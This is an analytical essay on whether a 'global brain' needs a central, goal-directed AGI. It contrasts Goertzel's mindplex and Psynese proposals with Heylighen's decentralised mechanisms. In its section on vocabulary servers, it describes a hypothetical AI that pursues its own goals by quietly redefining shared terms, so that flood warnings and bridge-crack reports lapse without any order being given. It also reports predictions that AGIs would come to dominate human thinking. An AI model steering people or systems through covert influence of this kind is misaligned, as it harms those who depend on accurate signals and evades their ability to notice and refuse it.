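# Whether a global brain needs a unified, goal-directed mind, and how it could get one

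## The global brain and what it would mean for it to have one mind

The global brain is the idea that people, computers and the networks between them form one thinking system, which takes in information, solves problems and makes decisions on a scale no person could manage. Its proponents disagree about whether it needs a centre. Ben Goertzel, an American mathematician and AI researcher, thinks it would benefit greatly from one. He wrote an abstract on the subject for the Global Brain Institute, a research group in Brussels, and the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) reposted it in January 2013 as *General Artificial Intelligence and the Global Brain*. In it he proposed that an artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI able to pursue many kinds of goals in many kinds of settings, could study what happens on the internet and serve as the global brain's "central conscious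 theater". This, he wrote, would give the global brain "a more unified and explicitly goal-directed form of cognition".

This claim is modest in some ways. Goertzel assumes that a global brain can exist without an AGI, and says only that an AGI would make its thinking more unified. He writes of "an AGI or community thereof", so the centre might be several systems. He expects the AGI to benefit too, by drawing on the content, software and people of the net. He also imagines it one day as a "global AI nanny" that helps society watch its own behaviour, though he grants that the drawbacks of this are as clear as the benefits. The claim is ambitious in pairing "unified" with "explicitly goal-directed", since a system could have either property without the other.

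### From Wells to the Brussels workshop

The hope that humanity might think as one is older than computers. *Conceptions of a Global Brain* traces much of the history. It is by Francis Heylighen, a cybernetics researcher in Brussels who has argued with Goertzel about the subject for years. From 1876, the philosopher Herbert Spencer compared society with an organism in great detail, but he did not extend the comparison to the mind. He wrote that consciousness is concentrated in a small part of an animal's body but spread through all the members of a society. In 1938, H. G. Wells proposed a "world brain", a permanent encyclopaedia open to everyone, with a large staff constantly correcting its index. He expected it to give people "the conception of a common purpose" and eventually bring world peace. A shared goal was therefore part of the idea early on, though Wells expected people to arrive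 at it through shared knowledge rather than have the encyclopaedia choose it for them.

Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a Jesuit and palaeontologist, gave the idea a spiritual form. He held that evolution increases both complexity and consciousness, and that a worldwide web of thought, the noosphere, would end in something like a single super-consciousness. The Vatican suppressed his views, and his main works were published only after his death in 1955. The name "global brain" comes from the British physicist Peter Russell, who put some of his hopes in meditation in his 1982 book. Russell also argued that a new level of organisation might be near because the world would soon have about ten billion people, roughly as many as there are neurons in a brain. Mayer-Kress and Barczys (1995), in *The Global Brain as an Emergent Structure from the Worldwide Computing Network*, applied Russell's idea to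 the internet. Heylighen dismisses the numerical argument because the brain is now usually estimated to have nearer a hundred billion neurons. He prefers the approach of Valentin Turchin, a Russian-American computer scientist who in 1977 described "metasystem transitions", in which a new level of control evolves over units that used to run themselves, as when single cells became multicellular animals. Turchin expected people to undergo a similar transition through direct links between their nervous systems.

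Turchin founded the Principia Cybernetica Project with Cliff Joslyn, who joined him in 1989, and Heylighen, who joined in 1990. The project was an attempt to write an evolutionary philosophy collaboratively over the internet. In 1996 Heylighen and Goertzel set up the Global Brain Group, which brought together most of the people working on the subject, and in July 2001 the group held a three-day workshop in Brussels. One aim was to agree on a definition, but the organisers already leaned towards a decentralised one. Before the workshop, they wrote in the Global Brain Workshop's *From Intelligent Networks to the Global Brain* (2001) that no individual, organisation or computer controls the global brain, and they asked for talks on systems whose intelligence is spread over many components.

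They got a wider range than that, judging by the abstracts the Global Brain Group collected. Goertzel, who sat on the organising committee, presented his company's AI engine as the cortex of the global brain and the possible seed of a "newly coherent" one. Heylighen thought most of the global brain was emerging from the bottom up, as channels for communication and trade improved, but he wanted some top-down agreements, such as the Kyoto protocol, for the hardest problems. Bill Hibbard, of the University of Wisconsin, pointed out that a person can know only about 200 others well. He argued that if the network is to keep growing and stay tightly connected, its largest nodes will have to be machines, whose values people can design. Bruce Edmonds, of Manchester Metropolitan University, denied that the internet as a whole could become a brain, because brains evolved in organisms that reproduce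 and face selection as units, and there is only one internet. He thought parts of it might become brains.

In IEET's version of his later interview with Heylighen, Goertzel recalled two big disputes from the workshop: whether the global brain already existed in 2001, and whether it would come about spontaneously or some group would have to engineer it. Heylighen put himself "nicely in the middle" on both. Whether a global brain has to be engineered is a separate question from whether it has a centre. Engineers designed the internet without a central controller, and a centre could also develop without anyone planning it.

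### Three things "coherent" can mean

The phrase "newly coherent" is appealing, but its exact meaning is unclear. People who write about the global brain often use "coherent" to mean *coordinated*, so that the parts' actions fit together and do not obstruct one another. PESA Agora's *Wiring the global brain* quotes a passage that uses the word this way, in which a nervous system makes an organism's activities more coherent while limiting friction and conflict. Heylighen also uses this sense when he describes how traces left on a shared website turn many people's separate edits into one coherent stream of work, a process called stigmergy.

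Philosophers and economists more often mean *consistency*, where the beliefs and preferences one would ascribe to the whole do not contradict one another. A town whose voters approve lower taxes, higher spending and a ban on borrowing is inconsistent, even if the vote itself ran smoothly. "Coherent" can also mean that the system has *a common explicit goal*, which the whole represents and acts on. Goertzel's phrase "explicitly goal-directed" describes this kind of coherence.

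Road traffic is coordinated without a common goal. Heylighen uses the rule of the road in Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Global Brain FAQ* to make a point about freedom: a driver who gives up the left-hand side of the road loses very little and can then go safely almost anywhere. The same rule also helps drivers coordinate. They keep to their side, stop at red lights and give way at roundabouts, and thousands of strangers pass within a metre or two of each other at speed, mostly unharmed. Each driver has their own destination and purpose, but the traffic as a whole has none. Sending every driver to the same place would turn the traffic into a convoy, which wouldn't help anyone who wanted to go somewhere else.

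A shared goal doesn't guarantee coordination either. Six-year-olds on the same football team all want to score, but they often get in each other's way.

### Explicit and implicit goals

The word "goal" needs a careful definition because nobody can ask the global brain what its goals are. An *explicit goal* is one that a system represents and uses to choose its actions, as a chess program does when it scores positions by how likely they are to lead to a win. An *implicit goal* is a state that a system reliably returns to or moves towards, whether or not anything in it represents that state. Living things have many implicit goals. *The Origins of Goal-Directedness*, from CLEA, Heylighen's research centre in Brussels, argues that plants and bacteria pursue goals without a nervous system or any inner representation of those goals.

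Heylighen's own definition comes from the mathematics of dynamical systems, which treats a system as a point moving through the space of its possible states. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Attractors* defines an attractor as a region of that space that the system can enter but not leave, and that contains no smaller region of the same kind. For example, a swinging pendulum ends up hanging straight down wherever it started. The starting points that lead to an attractor make up its basin, by analogy with the land that drains into a lake.

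Not every attractor is a goal. According to Principia Cybernetica Web's *Goal-directedness*, a pendulum comes to rest by itself, whereas a goal-directed system has to act to hold a state that would not otherwise be an equilibrium. Heylighen, in *The Meaning and Origin of Goal-Directedness*, therefore interprets a goal as a "far-from-equilibrium attractor". The system automatically corrects any disturbance that does not push it out of the attractor's basin.

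A thermostat shows how this works. Suppose that the air outside is at 5°C, and that a room cools by 0.2 degrees an hour for every degree by which it is warmer than the outside. The heater, when it runs, adds 6 degrees an hour. The thermostat, set to 20°C, switches the heater on when the room falls to 19.5°C and off when it reaches 20.5°C. If $T$ is the temperature of the room, then

$$\frac{dT}{dt} = -0.2\,(T - 5) + h,$$

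where $h$ is 6 with the heater on and 0 with it off.

At 20°C the room loses 0.2 × 15 = 3 degrees an hour with the heater off and gains a net 3 degrees an hour with it on. The temperature therefore keeps climbing for about 20 minutes and falling for about 20 minutes within a one-degree band, which is the attractor. If somebody leaves a window open until the room is at 15°C and then shuts it, the heater runs continuously and the room returns to the band after about 76 minutes. If a crowded party leaves the room at 25°C, the heater stays off and the room cools to the band, also in about 76 minutes. If somebody unplugs the heater, the temperature falls towards 5°C, the room's real equilibrium. Staying there takes no energy, while staying near 20°C requires the heater to run half the time for as long as the cold lasts.

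The basin also has an edge. Suppose the heater has a safety switch that shuts it down permanently above 40°C. If a small fire heats the room to 45°C, the switch trips, and the room then cools past 20°C and settles at 5°C.

The thermostat's goal is explicit, though barely. The device compares the temperature set on its dial with the measured temperature, and the result determines whether the heater runs. Setting the dial to 17°C brings the room to that temperature. *Goal Directedness, Chemical Organizations, and Cybernetic Mechanisms* (Busseniers, Veloz and Heylighen, 2021) mentions a case with no such setting. When predators multiply, prey become scarce, and the scarcity reduces the number of predators. This feedback limits the predator population, but no animal represents a target for its size, and changing that size would require changing the food supply or the birth rate. A chart of wolf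 numbers can look much like a chart of room temperature, and the attractor definition covers both, so finding out whether a goal is explicit requires examining the mechanism.

Even traffic has implicit goals in this sense. If one bridge into a city takes 20 minutes to cross and another takes 30, some drivers will switch to the faster one until the two times are about equal. If a lane closes on either bridge, drivers will switch again until the times even out, though no driver is aiming for that.

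It is partly a matter of choice how much disturbance a system must survive before the state it settles into counts as a goal. CLEA excludes convection cells, the rolling currents in a liquid heated from below, because a small drop in the temperature difference can destroy them. The philosopher Tugby doubts that the line is easy to draw, because definitions of a goal in terms of what a system would do under other conditions tend to admit counterexamples or become circular or trivial. So an implicit goal is weak evidence of a mind. A population of wolves has an implicit goal, and it would be surprising if the global brain did not have one too.

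### The global workspace

Goertzel's "theater" points to a theory of how a single brain achieves some unity. A *global workspace* is a shared channel of limited capacity that broadcasts one item at a time to all the specialised parts of a mind. In the interview with Goertzel, Heylighen explains that a brain does most of its work in parallel and unconsciously, but a difficult problem may need every specialised module at once. The brain then has to broadcast the problem to all of them, and it can broadcast only one problem at a time, which is why conscious thought goes step by step. For example, a driver can chat while steering, but if a child runs into the road, the conversation stops, and sight, memory and the braking foot all respond to the child. Goertzel told Heylighen that he had proposed, at the 2001 workshop, to use an advanced AI as an engineered workspace of this kind for the global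 brain. A workspace determines what all the parts attend to, but they may still have different goals.

Goertzel's proposal raises two questions. The first is whether coordination is enough for a global brain, or whether it also needs consistency and perhaps a common explicit goal. The second is what could provide what it needs. This could be an AGI at the centre, rules, markets and shared records with nothing at the centre, or a procedure that lets a group of separate minds act as one.

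## Goertzel's case for a central AGI

Goertzel's 2013 abstract is only a few sentences long and leaves out most of his reasoning. He gave more of it in a 2003 paper and in his 2011 interview with Heylighen, which IEET published. Put together, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. The internet and its users hold enormous knowledge and skill, but nothing organises them to attack, as a whole, problems far too hard for any one person.
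2. Problems that hard need the concentrated attention of the whole system.
3. A sufficiently advanced AGI could supply this attention by acting as the network's global workspace.
4. The AGI would gain from the network in return, because it could learn from the content, software and people it found there.

Goertzel concludes that an AGI at the centre would make the global brain's thinking more unified and more explicitly goal-directed. The fourth premise explains why people who had built an AGI would want to connect it to the network, but it does little to support his conclusion.

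Goertzel qualified the first premise. He told Heylighen that the global brain of 2011 was not set up to "explicitly attack" such problems, though it might do so implicitly. Feeding eight billion people may be an example. Farmers, plant breeders, shipping firms and banks mostly manage it between them, although none of them works on the whole problem.

The second premise was more of a conjecture. Goertzel wondered whether a future global brain might take on problems bigger than any person could solve, which would create bottlenecks like those in a human brain. Heylighen saw no particular reason to expect this, since billions of people and computers can work on many hard problems at once. But some problems are easier to divide than others. Volunteers who search satellite photographs for a lost aircraft can each take one square. The engineers who design an aircraft can't divide the work as easily,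 because a heavier engine needs a stronger wing, which adds weight, which calls for more thrust. Concentrated attention should help the engineers much more than the searchers. Even so, engineers can coordinate much of their work through shared drawings and meetings, so it doesn't follow that they need an AGI to direct their attention.

Heylighen also thought that the knowledge on the internet mattered more than the AGI. He suspected that Watson, IBM's question-answering system, would be of little use without the data that people had collected for it. Goertzel replied that Watson only looked things up, whereas an AGI would use what it read in its own thinking and might come up with ideas quite unlike anything it had read. This reply matters for the third premise, because a workspace that only passed problems on would not need general intelligence, since a mailing list can do that. The case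 for an AGI has to be that it would understand which problems deserved everyone's attention and what the answers meant when taken together.

### Mindplexes

Goertzel's *Mindplexes* (2003) describes how such a centre might work. A *mindplex*, a word he credits to the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, is an intelligent system whose members are also intelligent systems. The members exchange large amounts of information, but each keeps its own control system and "theater of consciousness". The collective also has a powerful control system and an active theatre of its own.

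In a mindplex, the whole and its parts are both extremely powerful, and neither dominates the other. By this definition, neither a person nor a social group is a mindplex. A healthy person may have several subpersonalities, but they serve the person as a whole. In a social group, the individuals dominate. A chess club can decide where to hold its Christmas dinner, but it thinks much more crudely than its members do.

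The paper divides the growth of the global brain into three phases. In Phase 1, where Goertzel placed the world of 2003, computers and networks help people share ideas and work together. In Phase 2, the "intelligent Internet", the computer systems have become a coherent mind, or a set of coherent minds. Phase 3 is the Singularity, when technology transforms intelligence so completely that nobody today can usefully predict the result. Goertzel suggests that Phase 2 can be recognised when explaining any one part of the net requires referring to the whole, whereas in 2003 events on the net were best explained by its parts, such as a particular website or e-mail virus.

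Goertzel expected the intelligent internet to contain clusters of AI servers, each cluster a mind and many of them mindplexes. These clusters would assign problems to ordinary computers and advise the machines that run businesses. The network as a whole could then become a larger mindplex that includes people.

Goertzel took the details from Novamente, an AI system his company was developing. Novamente stores knowledge as a network of "Atoms". Some Atoms are nodes, such as the concept of a cat, and others are links, such as the one from "cat" to "animal". Each Atom has an attention value and a truth value, which records how probable a statement is and how much evidence supports it. A nonlinear equation uses the attention values to divide the system's resources among the Atoms. About two dozen programs called MindAgents continually work on the Atoms.

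A rule much simpler than Novamente's shows why the equation is nonlinear. Suppose two topics start with 60% and 40% of a system's attention. At each step, the system squares both shares and rescales them to total 100%. Over three steps, the leading topic's share rises from 60% to 69%, 84% and then 96%. If the system doubled both shares instead of squaring them, rescaling would return them to 60% and 40%.

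Goertzel expected Novamente's equation to produce a "moving bubble of attention", a set of Atoms that takes up most of the system's resources at a given moment. The bubble would be the system's conscious theatre, and all the MindAgents' methods could act freely on whatever was in it. Under the squaring rule alone, the topic that started with the most attention would always keep it, so the bubble can move only if neglected topics can regain attention, for instance when new information arrives.

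A bubble of attention might let one AI concentrate, but a mindplex also needs many AIs to share their thoughts. Novamentes can copy Atoms to one another directly instead of talking, but the meaning of an Atom lies largely in its links to other Atoms. To send "cat" accurately, a Novamente would also have to send "animal", "fur" and "mouse", then everything linked to those, and so on until it had sent its whole memory.

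Goertzel's solution was a language called *Psynese*. A Psynese vocabulary is a collection of standard Atoms that approximate the most important concepts in a community of Novamentes. A special Novamente, the vocabulary server, stores these Atoms and mediates between the other Novamentes. A sender can explain an unusual concept in terms of standard ones without having to explain those too.

### How a vocabulary server could steer its members

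Goertzel's own example of Psynese is an AI that wants to say that Russians are crazy but dislikes the server's definition of "crazy". A less rude example shows the steering better. Suppose that one Novamente watches river levels, another operates the gates of a dam, and both use a vocabulary server called PV. The river system wants to tell the dam system that the river is dangerous. In Goertzel's notation, it sends:

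`InheritanceLink river/PV dangerous/PV`

An InheritanceLink means roughly that the first thing is an example of the second, as a cat is an example of an animal. The ending "/PV" means that a word is used as PV defines it. Suppose PV defines "dangerous" as likely to do serious harm within a week. The dam system has this definition, so it releases some water to make room for the flood.

If the river system dislikes PV's definition, it can write `dangerous/PV1` and so use the definition from another server, PV1. Or it can use its own concept and explain it:

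`InheritanceLink river/PV dangerous`

`InheritanceLink dangerous fast-rising/PV`

`InheritanceLink dangerous near-houses/PV`

It still relies on PV for "fast-rising" and "near-houses". It could define those too, but at some point it has to accept the community's meanings as close enough.

So far, PV is little more than a dictionary. Goertzel then turns the servers into active minds with "their own feelings, goals and motivations". Suppose PV wants to save water for the summer and redefines "dangerous" as likely to do serious harm within two days. The next time a flood is five days away, the river system does not call the river dangerous, so the dam's gates stay shut even though PV has not given either system an order.

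The river system can still spell out the old meaning, but that takes a longer message, and the dam system has to interpret an unfamiliar concept. The river system will therefore probably do this only when a lot is at stake. Goertzel also expects Novamentes to think in Psynese at least as much as people think in language, so after a while the river system may give less attention to floods that are five days away.

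The members influence PV too. Goertzel describes the contents of a server's mind as a kind of "nonlinear weighted average" of the minds it serves. If enough members keep using the one-week meaning, PV's definition should drift back towards it, unless PV's own goals outweigh theirs. Members can also leave for PV1, so PV's power depends partly on how much they would lose by leaving.

A mind that could act only through vocabulary would find it hard to pursue a very specific goal, because redefining a word can also affect systems unrelated to that goal. When PV redefines "dangerous" to save water, for example, a system that inspects bridges may stop reporting a crack that will give way in five days. PV could avoid this by creating a separate concept for rivers, but it would need to foresee the problem.

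Goertzel uses this arrangement as a model for a global brain that includes people. The theatre of the central AGI would contain ideas from many individuals, and the AGI, motivated by its own goals, would conceive new ideas that guided them. It would not force anyone to do anything, but people who wanted to use the same databases, mailing lists and vocabularies as everyone else would have to take part in its activities.

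In 2003, Goertzel thought that belonging to a mindplex need not be more oppressive than belonging to a social group. By 2011 he had some doubts. He suspected that people would feel just as free however organised and goal-oriented the global brain became, because people are so good at telling themselves that they are free. But he thought they would in some sense be less free under the influence of a highly conscious, well-organised entity than under that of a fairly chaotic environment. The dam example supports his later view, because the dam system never receives an order that it could refuse.

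### From shared attention to a shared goal

A workspace would unify the global brain's attention, but that isn't enough to give it a common goal. A town meeting can spend a whole evening on one proposal for a bypass, with everyone following every word, and end with half the town wanting the road and the other half determined to stop it. To reach Goertzel's conclusion, the argument needs a further premise:

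5. The AGI has explicit goals of its own, and these goals help determine what the rest of the network does.

Goertzel supplies this premise in the 2003 paper, where he gives the servers goals and shows how they could influence their members. He also promised only a "more" explicitly goal-directed global brain, so the AGI's influence would not have to be complete.

An AGI's explicit goal would be the global brain's goal only to the extent that the AGI directed what people and machines actually did. A newspaper editor who wants the country to give up meat can put the subject on the front page every morning, but if people keep eating meat, the goal is still only the editor's. An AGI that influenced people and machines through vocabulary alone would probably direct them quite loosely. One that also allocated computing power or money would have a stronger claim to setting the global brain's goal,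 but it would be closer to giving orders.

Psynese should do more for coordination. Goertzel expects it to be far less ambiguous than human language, so AIs would misunderstand each other less often. But it would not make the global brain consistent. Two systems can agree on exactly what "dangerous" means and still disagree about whether the river is dangerous. A shared vocabulary would at least let them find out that they disagree.

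An essay by Goertzel that IEET published in 2015 seems to contradict the 2013 abstract. In it, he wonders whether a design for a humanoid robot that he and several others discussed over dinner in Hong Kong was a thought of the global brain. He decides that the global brain lacks the "extremely pushy, particular goal system" that people get from their hindbrains. He calls it an open-ended intelligence, a term from two researchers at the Global Brain Institute for a system that keeps creating new patterns and overcoming its own boundaries. He writes that people are open-ended too, but that it is roughly accurate to describe them as pursuing particular goals, whereas he thinks it is wrong to describe the global brain that way.

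The best way to reconcile the two texts is to read the essay as describing the global brain of 2015 and the abstract as describing what an AGI could make of it. If nothing in the network supplies strong goals, an AGI might supply them. The essay predicts that AGIs will gradually replace people as the places where the global brain's vague trends become explicit ideas, until the global brain has turned into a kind of upload of itself. But Goertzel says there that nobody can know what it would become, and he doesn't claim that it would be more goal-directed. The essay is therefore compatible with the fifth premise but gives no reason to believe it.

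### One centre or several

If the centre were a community of AGIs, as the 2013 abstract allows, each would have its own bubble of attention and its own goals, and they could easily steer the network toward conflicting ends. Suppose PV narrows the meaning of "dangerous" to save water, while PV1 widens it to prevent floods. If the river system adopts PV1's meaning and the dam system keeps using PV's, the two systems may work together less well than they did when the servers were only dictionaries.

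Goertzel's best reply is that a community of AIs could itself be a mindplex. The 2003 paper allows for mindplexes whose members are mindplexes, and he considers it likely that a family of closely interacting AIs would form one within the larger global brain. The global brain would then have a single centre composed of many minds. However, Goertzel concedes that rich communication alone does not turn a community into a mindplex, which is why he gave the servers minds of their own. A community of several servers would also need something to unify it.

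The philosopher Susan Schneider (2026), in *From LLMs to the Global Brain*, also leaves open how many global brains there will be. She argues that increasingly capable AI systems will connect people, cloud platforms and internet-linked devices into one or more global brain networks, which will "evolve goals" and behave like agents. This could also lead to something like the fifth premise, since goals could develop in the network without anyone putting them there. Such goals might be implicit, though, like the limit on a population of wolves. And if several networks each developed their own goals, the world would have several global brains with no goal in common.

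The balance between the two levels of a mindplex is also hard to reconcile with Goertzel's predictions. In the 2011 interview, he said that AGI minds would "come to dominate" the global brain's dynamics once they were more generally intelligent than people, and would eventually outgrow its human part. He could fairly reply that the definition of a mindplex rules out one *level* dominating the other but allows some members to matter more than others. A mindplex of a thousand AGIs and eight billion people could keep its members and the whole in balance even if the AGIs did nearly all the important thinking.

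The reply fails if the dominant AGI is the central one, because the collective level would then dominate after all. Even if the reply works, it offers people rather little. When Goertzel said that a mindplex need not be oppressive, he assumed that its human members would be strong, independent minds within it. But they could remain independent even if their thinking had little effect.

### The move towards decentralised AI

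Much of Goertzel's recent work is on AI that no company or government owns, which has long interested him. He recalled the arrival of the web in a 2026 debate on Liron Shapira's show Doom Debates, published with a transcript as *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER*. He said it convinced him that an AI should run as many nodes on machines all over the world, which would coordinate "with no central owner or controller".

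A global brain could easily have a central conscious theatre without having an owner. A country has a government but no owner, and a global brain could have a locus of control that ran on thousands of people's computers. A central theatre is harder to reconcile with having no controller, because it would have to influence the nodes without controlling them, much as PV influences the dam.

In *Distributed, decentralized, and democratized artificial intelligence*, Montes and Goertzel (2019) object that a few giant corporations dominate AI and look after their own stakeholders, while many businesses can't afford to develop AI and independent developers struggle to find customers. They propose a decentralised market in which AIs can also work together. Their case study is SingularityNET, the network that Goertzel leads, and they see the infrastructure for coordinated action between AIs as a route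 to AGI. In this paper, AGI may grow out of a network of more limited AIs, whereas in the 2013 abstract an AGI unifies a network that already exists.

*From AGI to ASI* (2026) cites the 2019 paper for the idea that superintelligence might be a collective property of many specialised AGI agents. The 2026 paper allows for both decentralised coordination, through prices and auctions, and centralised coordination, for example by an AGI chief executive who can in some sense talk to every employee. A human chief executive who spent ten minutes with each of 100,000 employees would need about eight years of full-time work. An AI that could run 100,000 conversations at once would need ten minutes. If the results could be combined, a central AGI would avoid one of the main problems that lead human organisations to have layers of managers. This argument for a centre is more practical than anything in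 the 2013 abstract, but it shows only that a centre could handle coordination on that scale, and markets might be able to as well.

Goertzel has also loosened his idea of a mindplex. Passages from his later book *The Consciousness Explosion* describe it as a collection of minds, each with its own goal system, that can interact much more closely than people can. They might put thoughts directly into each other's minds, adopt each other's goals for a while, or fuse into a group mind and then separate again. The 2003 definition required a powerful control system for the whole, whereas this one lets the members be unified only some of the time. Goertzel also writes that the global brain, "rather than any individual AGI software system or robot", will become superintelligent.

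He repeated the decentralised part of this view in a late 2025 interview with UX Magazine. He said the internet was turning into a system of AI agents, as he had long expected, and that he hoped to launch the first human-level AGI on an open network with "no single owner or controller". He admitted that his team had been too ignorant in 2017 to build SingularityNET's economy of AI agents properly.

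Goertzel has continued to favour an explicit goal. In the debate with Shapira, he rejected the idea of building a neutral superintelligence and seeing what happened. He wanted to "explicitly put a compassionate and beneficial goal system into the AGI". He argued that if there is a basin of attraction for compassionate AGIs, people should build one well inside the basin and not near the edge. He said he had convinced himself mathematically that a system well above human level could keep such goals while it rewrote its own code. He had not managed to prove the same for a system only just at human level, which would find it harder to predict the effects of its changes.

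Goertzel therefore now seems to think that each AGI should have an explicit goal, preferably a compassionate one, and that no one should own the network they form. Many AGIs could share a goal this way without a centre, but they would still have to coordinate. For example, two compassionate AGIs acting for different patients may both seek the same kidney, and their compassion doesn't settle who gets it. As far as these statements show, Goertzel hasn't abandoned the idea of a central theatre, but his later work depends on it much less.

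### What exists so far

When Goertzel published the mindplex paper in 2003, Novamente consisted of a 2,000-page design and about 50,000 lines of code, which implemented roughly a quarter of it. Biologists were already using parts of Novamente to analyse genetic data. Goertzel acknowledged that the vocabulary servers with minds of their own were speculation.

Novamente's successor, OpenCog, kept its basic structure, a network of Atoms known as the Atomspace. *What Kind of Programming Language Best Suits Integrative AGI?* (2020) describes a neural network in the OpenCog design that allocated attention. It also describes how Cisco, the networking company, used OpenCog to combine the results of several vision systems and draw conclusions about street scenes, such as whether someone was jaywalking. This brings the output of several specialised systems together in one place, but it is far from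 a conscious theatre for the internet.

OpenCog's successor is Hyperon. *OpenCog Hyperon* (2023) describes a new programming language, MeTTa, whose programs are part of the Atomspace and can rewrite it, including their own code. Robotics and Automation News reported that at the Web Summit in Lisbon, SingularityNET and its partners released a first alpha version of Hyperon and a developers' version of ASI:Chain, a blockchain for decentralised AI. Goertzel told UX Magazine that his team could now run programs on a billion nodes and links, using an Atomspace spread over many machines. At the time of the 2026 debate, he said that the infrastructure "basically works" and that the team was starting to move two decades of AGI prototypes onto it.

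OmegaClaw, a prototype AI agent, already uses some of these tools. It combines a large language model with a symbolic memory of what it has done and why, and it can rewrite its own code while it talks to a user. Goertzel told Shapira that it sometimes misunderstood what people wanted and occasionally broke itself with its own modifications. The team therefore changed it to test modifications on a clone first. It did not yet have a sophisticated goal system, but Goertzel planned to add one by the end of the summer.

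The shared memory, the language and much of the infrastructure exist, but the vocabulary servers with their own goals, the mindplex and the central theatre for the internet are still proposals. No one has properly tested Goertzel's theory of how they would work together.

The AGI itself might come from somewhere else. *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), published by the AGI Society, which Goertzel leads, examines statements by Jensen Huang, the head of NVIDIA, and Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, that AGI had arrived or probably had with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. It notes that neither man gave a definition or a test. It also discusses Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3, where an AI has to explore unfamiliar environments and work out the aim without instructions. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard set-up and 99.9% with one that preserved its reasoning between requests. These results make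 the third premise look much more plausible than it did in 2003, at least as far as ability goes. To serve as a workspace, such a system would also need people and other programs across the network to bring it their problems and act on what it sent back.

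## Heylighen's case for a global brain with no centre

Heylighen thinks people and machines can bring their problems directly to each other, without an AGI to collect them. In his view, the global brain's intelligence comes from interactions between all its components and is "not localized in any particular individual, organization, or computer system".

Heylighen thinks that people who look for a controller of the global brain are repeating an old mistake about the human brain. In *The Global Brain as a Model of the Future Information Society* (2017), he writes that most people imagine the mind as a human-like agent who sits inside the brain and runs the body. This is the homunculus fallacy, from the Latin for "little man". The little man doesn't explain the mind, because he would need a mind of his own, and so presumably an even smaller man inside his head. Heylighen instead describes the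 brain as a network of neurons in which vast numbers of processes run at once. Some help each other, and others compete to become the focus of attention for a while.

This is a good argument against the idea that a mind *must* have a controller. It is weaker against Goertzel, who doesn't use a central AGI to explain where intelligence comes from. Saying that a system has a controller, as a ship has a captain, is not in itself a fallacy. Heylighen therefore also has to show how a network could manage without a controller, and much of his work is about the mechanisms for doing so.

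### Stigmergy

The simplest mechanism is stigmergy, in which agents respond to traces that others have left in a shared environment. Heylighen and the evolutionary biologist David Sloan Wilson discuss it at length in *Glimpsing the Global Brain* (2021). Heylighen's example is the termite mound. Termites drop bits of mud containing pheromones, which attract other termites to drop their own mud in the same place. The higher a pile gets, the more termites it attracts.

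Termites only add more of the same, whereas people who edit Wikipedia can also correct what they find. An invented article about a lighthouse shows how this might go:

1. A holidaymaker writes two sentences, which give the lighthouse's location and say that builders finished it in 1870.
2. A reader doubts the date but doesn't know the right one, so she adds a "citation needed" tag.
3. A retired engineer sees the tag, finds an old newspaper report that the builders finished in 1872, corrects the date and cites the newspaper.
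4. Another editor notices the new date and adds the lighthouse to a list of buildings completed in 1872.
5. A photographer reading the list finds that the lighthouse has no picture, and uploads one.

These five people have never met, and nobody gave them orders. Each could see from the page what needed doing. The tag was especially useful because it let the reader hand a job to the engineer without knowing he existed.

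The result is coordinated but may not be consistent. An article on the history of the island could keep the date 1870 for years, until somebody happens to read both articles. The editors don't need a common goal either. The photographer, for example, may only want people to see her photographs. Wikipedia isn't a pure case of stigmergy, because administrators can lock pages and block editors, but they don't decide what most people write.

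### Challenges and links

Heylighen compares stigmergy, such as editing Wikipedia, to hormones, which a cell under stress releases into the blood for any other cell that can respond. But some messages should go only to particular people. An e-mail works this way, like the signal of a neuron, which reaches only the neurons it is connected to. Targeted messages can be more precise, but the network has to learn where to send each one.

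Heylighen calls what travels through such a network a *challenge*, which can be a problem, an opportunity or a question. An agent often deals with part of a challenge and passes on the rest. For example, a cyclist finds an underpass flooded and reports it to the council. A council worker pumps out the water, discovers that cement has blocked the drain, and tells a building inspector, who finds a builder up the hill washing out his mixers in the street. The challenge changed from a flooded underpass to a careless builder as it was passed on, and nobody needed to understand the connection at the start.

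In *The Global Brain*, Heylighen models people and devices as agents in a network of weighted, one-way links. A link's weight increases whenever agents benefit from the challenges that pass along it. The network is supposed to organise itself as agents strengthen useful links and drop unproductive ones.

For example, suppose a landlord divides her repair jobs between two plumbers, Ben and Carla, in proportion to the weights of her links to them, which start out equal. Ben's repairs last 80% of the time and Carla's 20%, so after each month she increases the weight of Ben's link by 80% and Carla's by 20%. Ben's share of the work rises from 50% to 60% after one month, 69% after two and 98% after ten, without the landlord having to find out why he is better.

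The same rule also makes the landlord slow to change her mind. If Ben gets careless and Carla improves, so that their success rates swap, their shares will take another ten months to become equal again. It may well take longer, because Carla now gets so few jobs that the landlord has little chance to notice she has improved.

### Bottlenecks and broadcasts

Because many challenges can move through a network at once, Heylighen doubted that the global brain would develop a bottleneck like the human brain's, which limits it to one problem at a time. But when Goertzel suggested in IEET's 2011 interview that extremely hard problems might create one, Heylighen agreed that this needed further investigation.

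Billions of people are less help with work that is hard to divide, such as designing an aircraft. If a tenth of the work has to happen one step after another, even an unlimited number of helpers can't finish it more than ten times as fast as one person. But this alone wouldn't give the global brain a bottleneck like a human being's, because everybody else could work on other problems in the meantime.

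A person also has to decide one thing at a time because they have only one body. Somebody at a junction can't turn both left and right. The global brain has billions of bodies, so it can try two cancer drugs or two kinds of school at once. But they all share one atmosphere, so if some countries wanted to cool the planet by reflecting sunlight into space and others didn't, the world could not follow both policies. Goertzel's bottleneck therefore seems more likely for choices between mutually exclusive options than for problems that are just very hard. Even then, a treaty or a vote might settle the matter as well as an AGI would.

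Heylighen did think that some emergencies would require a broadcast to every part of the global brain, such as a terrorist attack on the scale of 9/11, an emerging pandemic or contact with an alien civilisation. Otherwise, he expected more important problems to reach more people. A revolution in a Middle Eastern country would interest most people in the region and decision-makers elsewhere, but probably not farmers in Latin America. Limiting the audience saves a lot of attention. If eight billion people each spent one minute reading a warning, they would spend about 15,000 years in total.

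News media have long done this kind of selection, though Heylighen thought short-term political and economic motives biased it. He hoped the global brain would do better, and mentioned how search engines pick out the most important websites and news. Goertzel pointed out that this broadcasting was rather varied and had no common hub like the brain's. He thought a hub might still develop as the global brain took on more complex problems.

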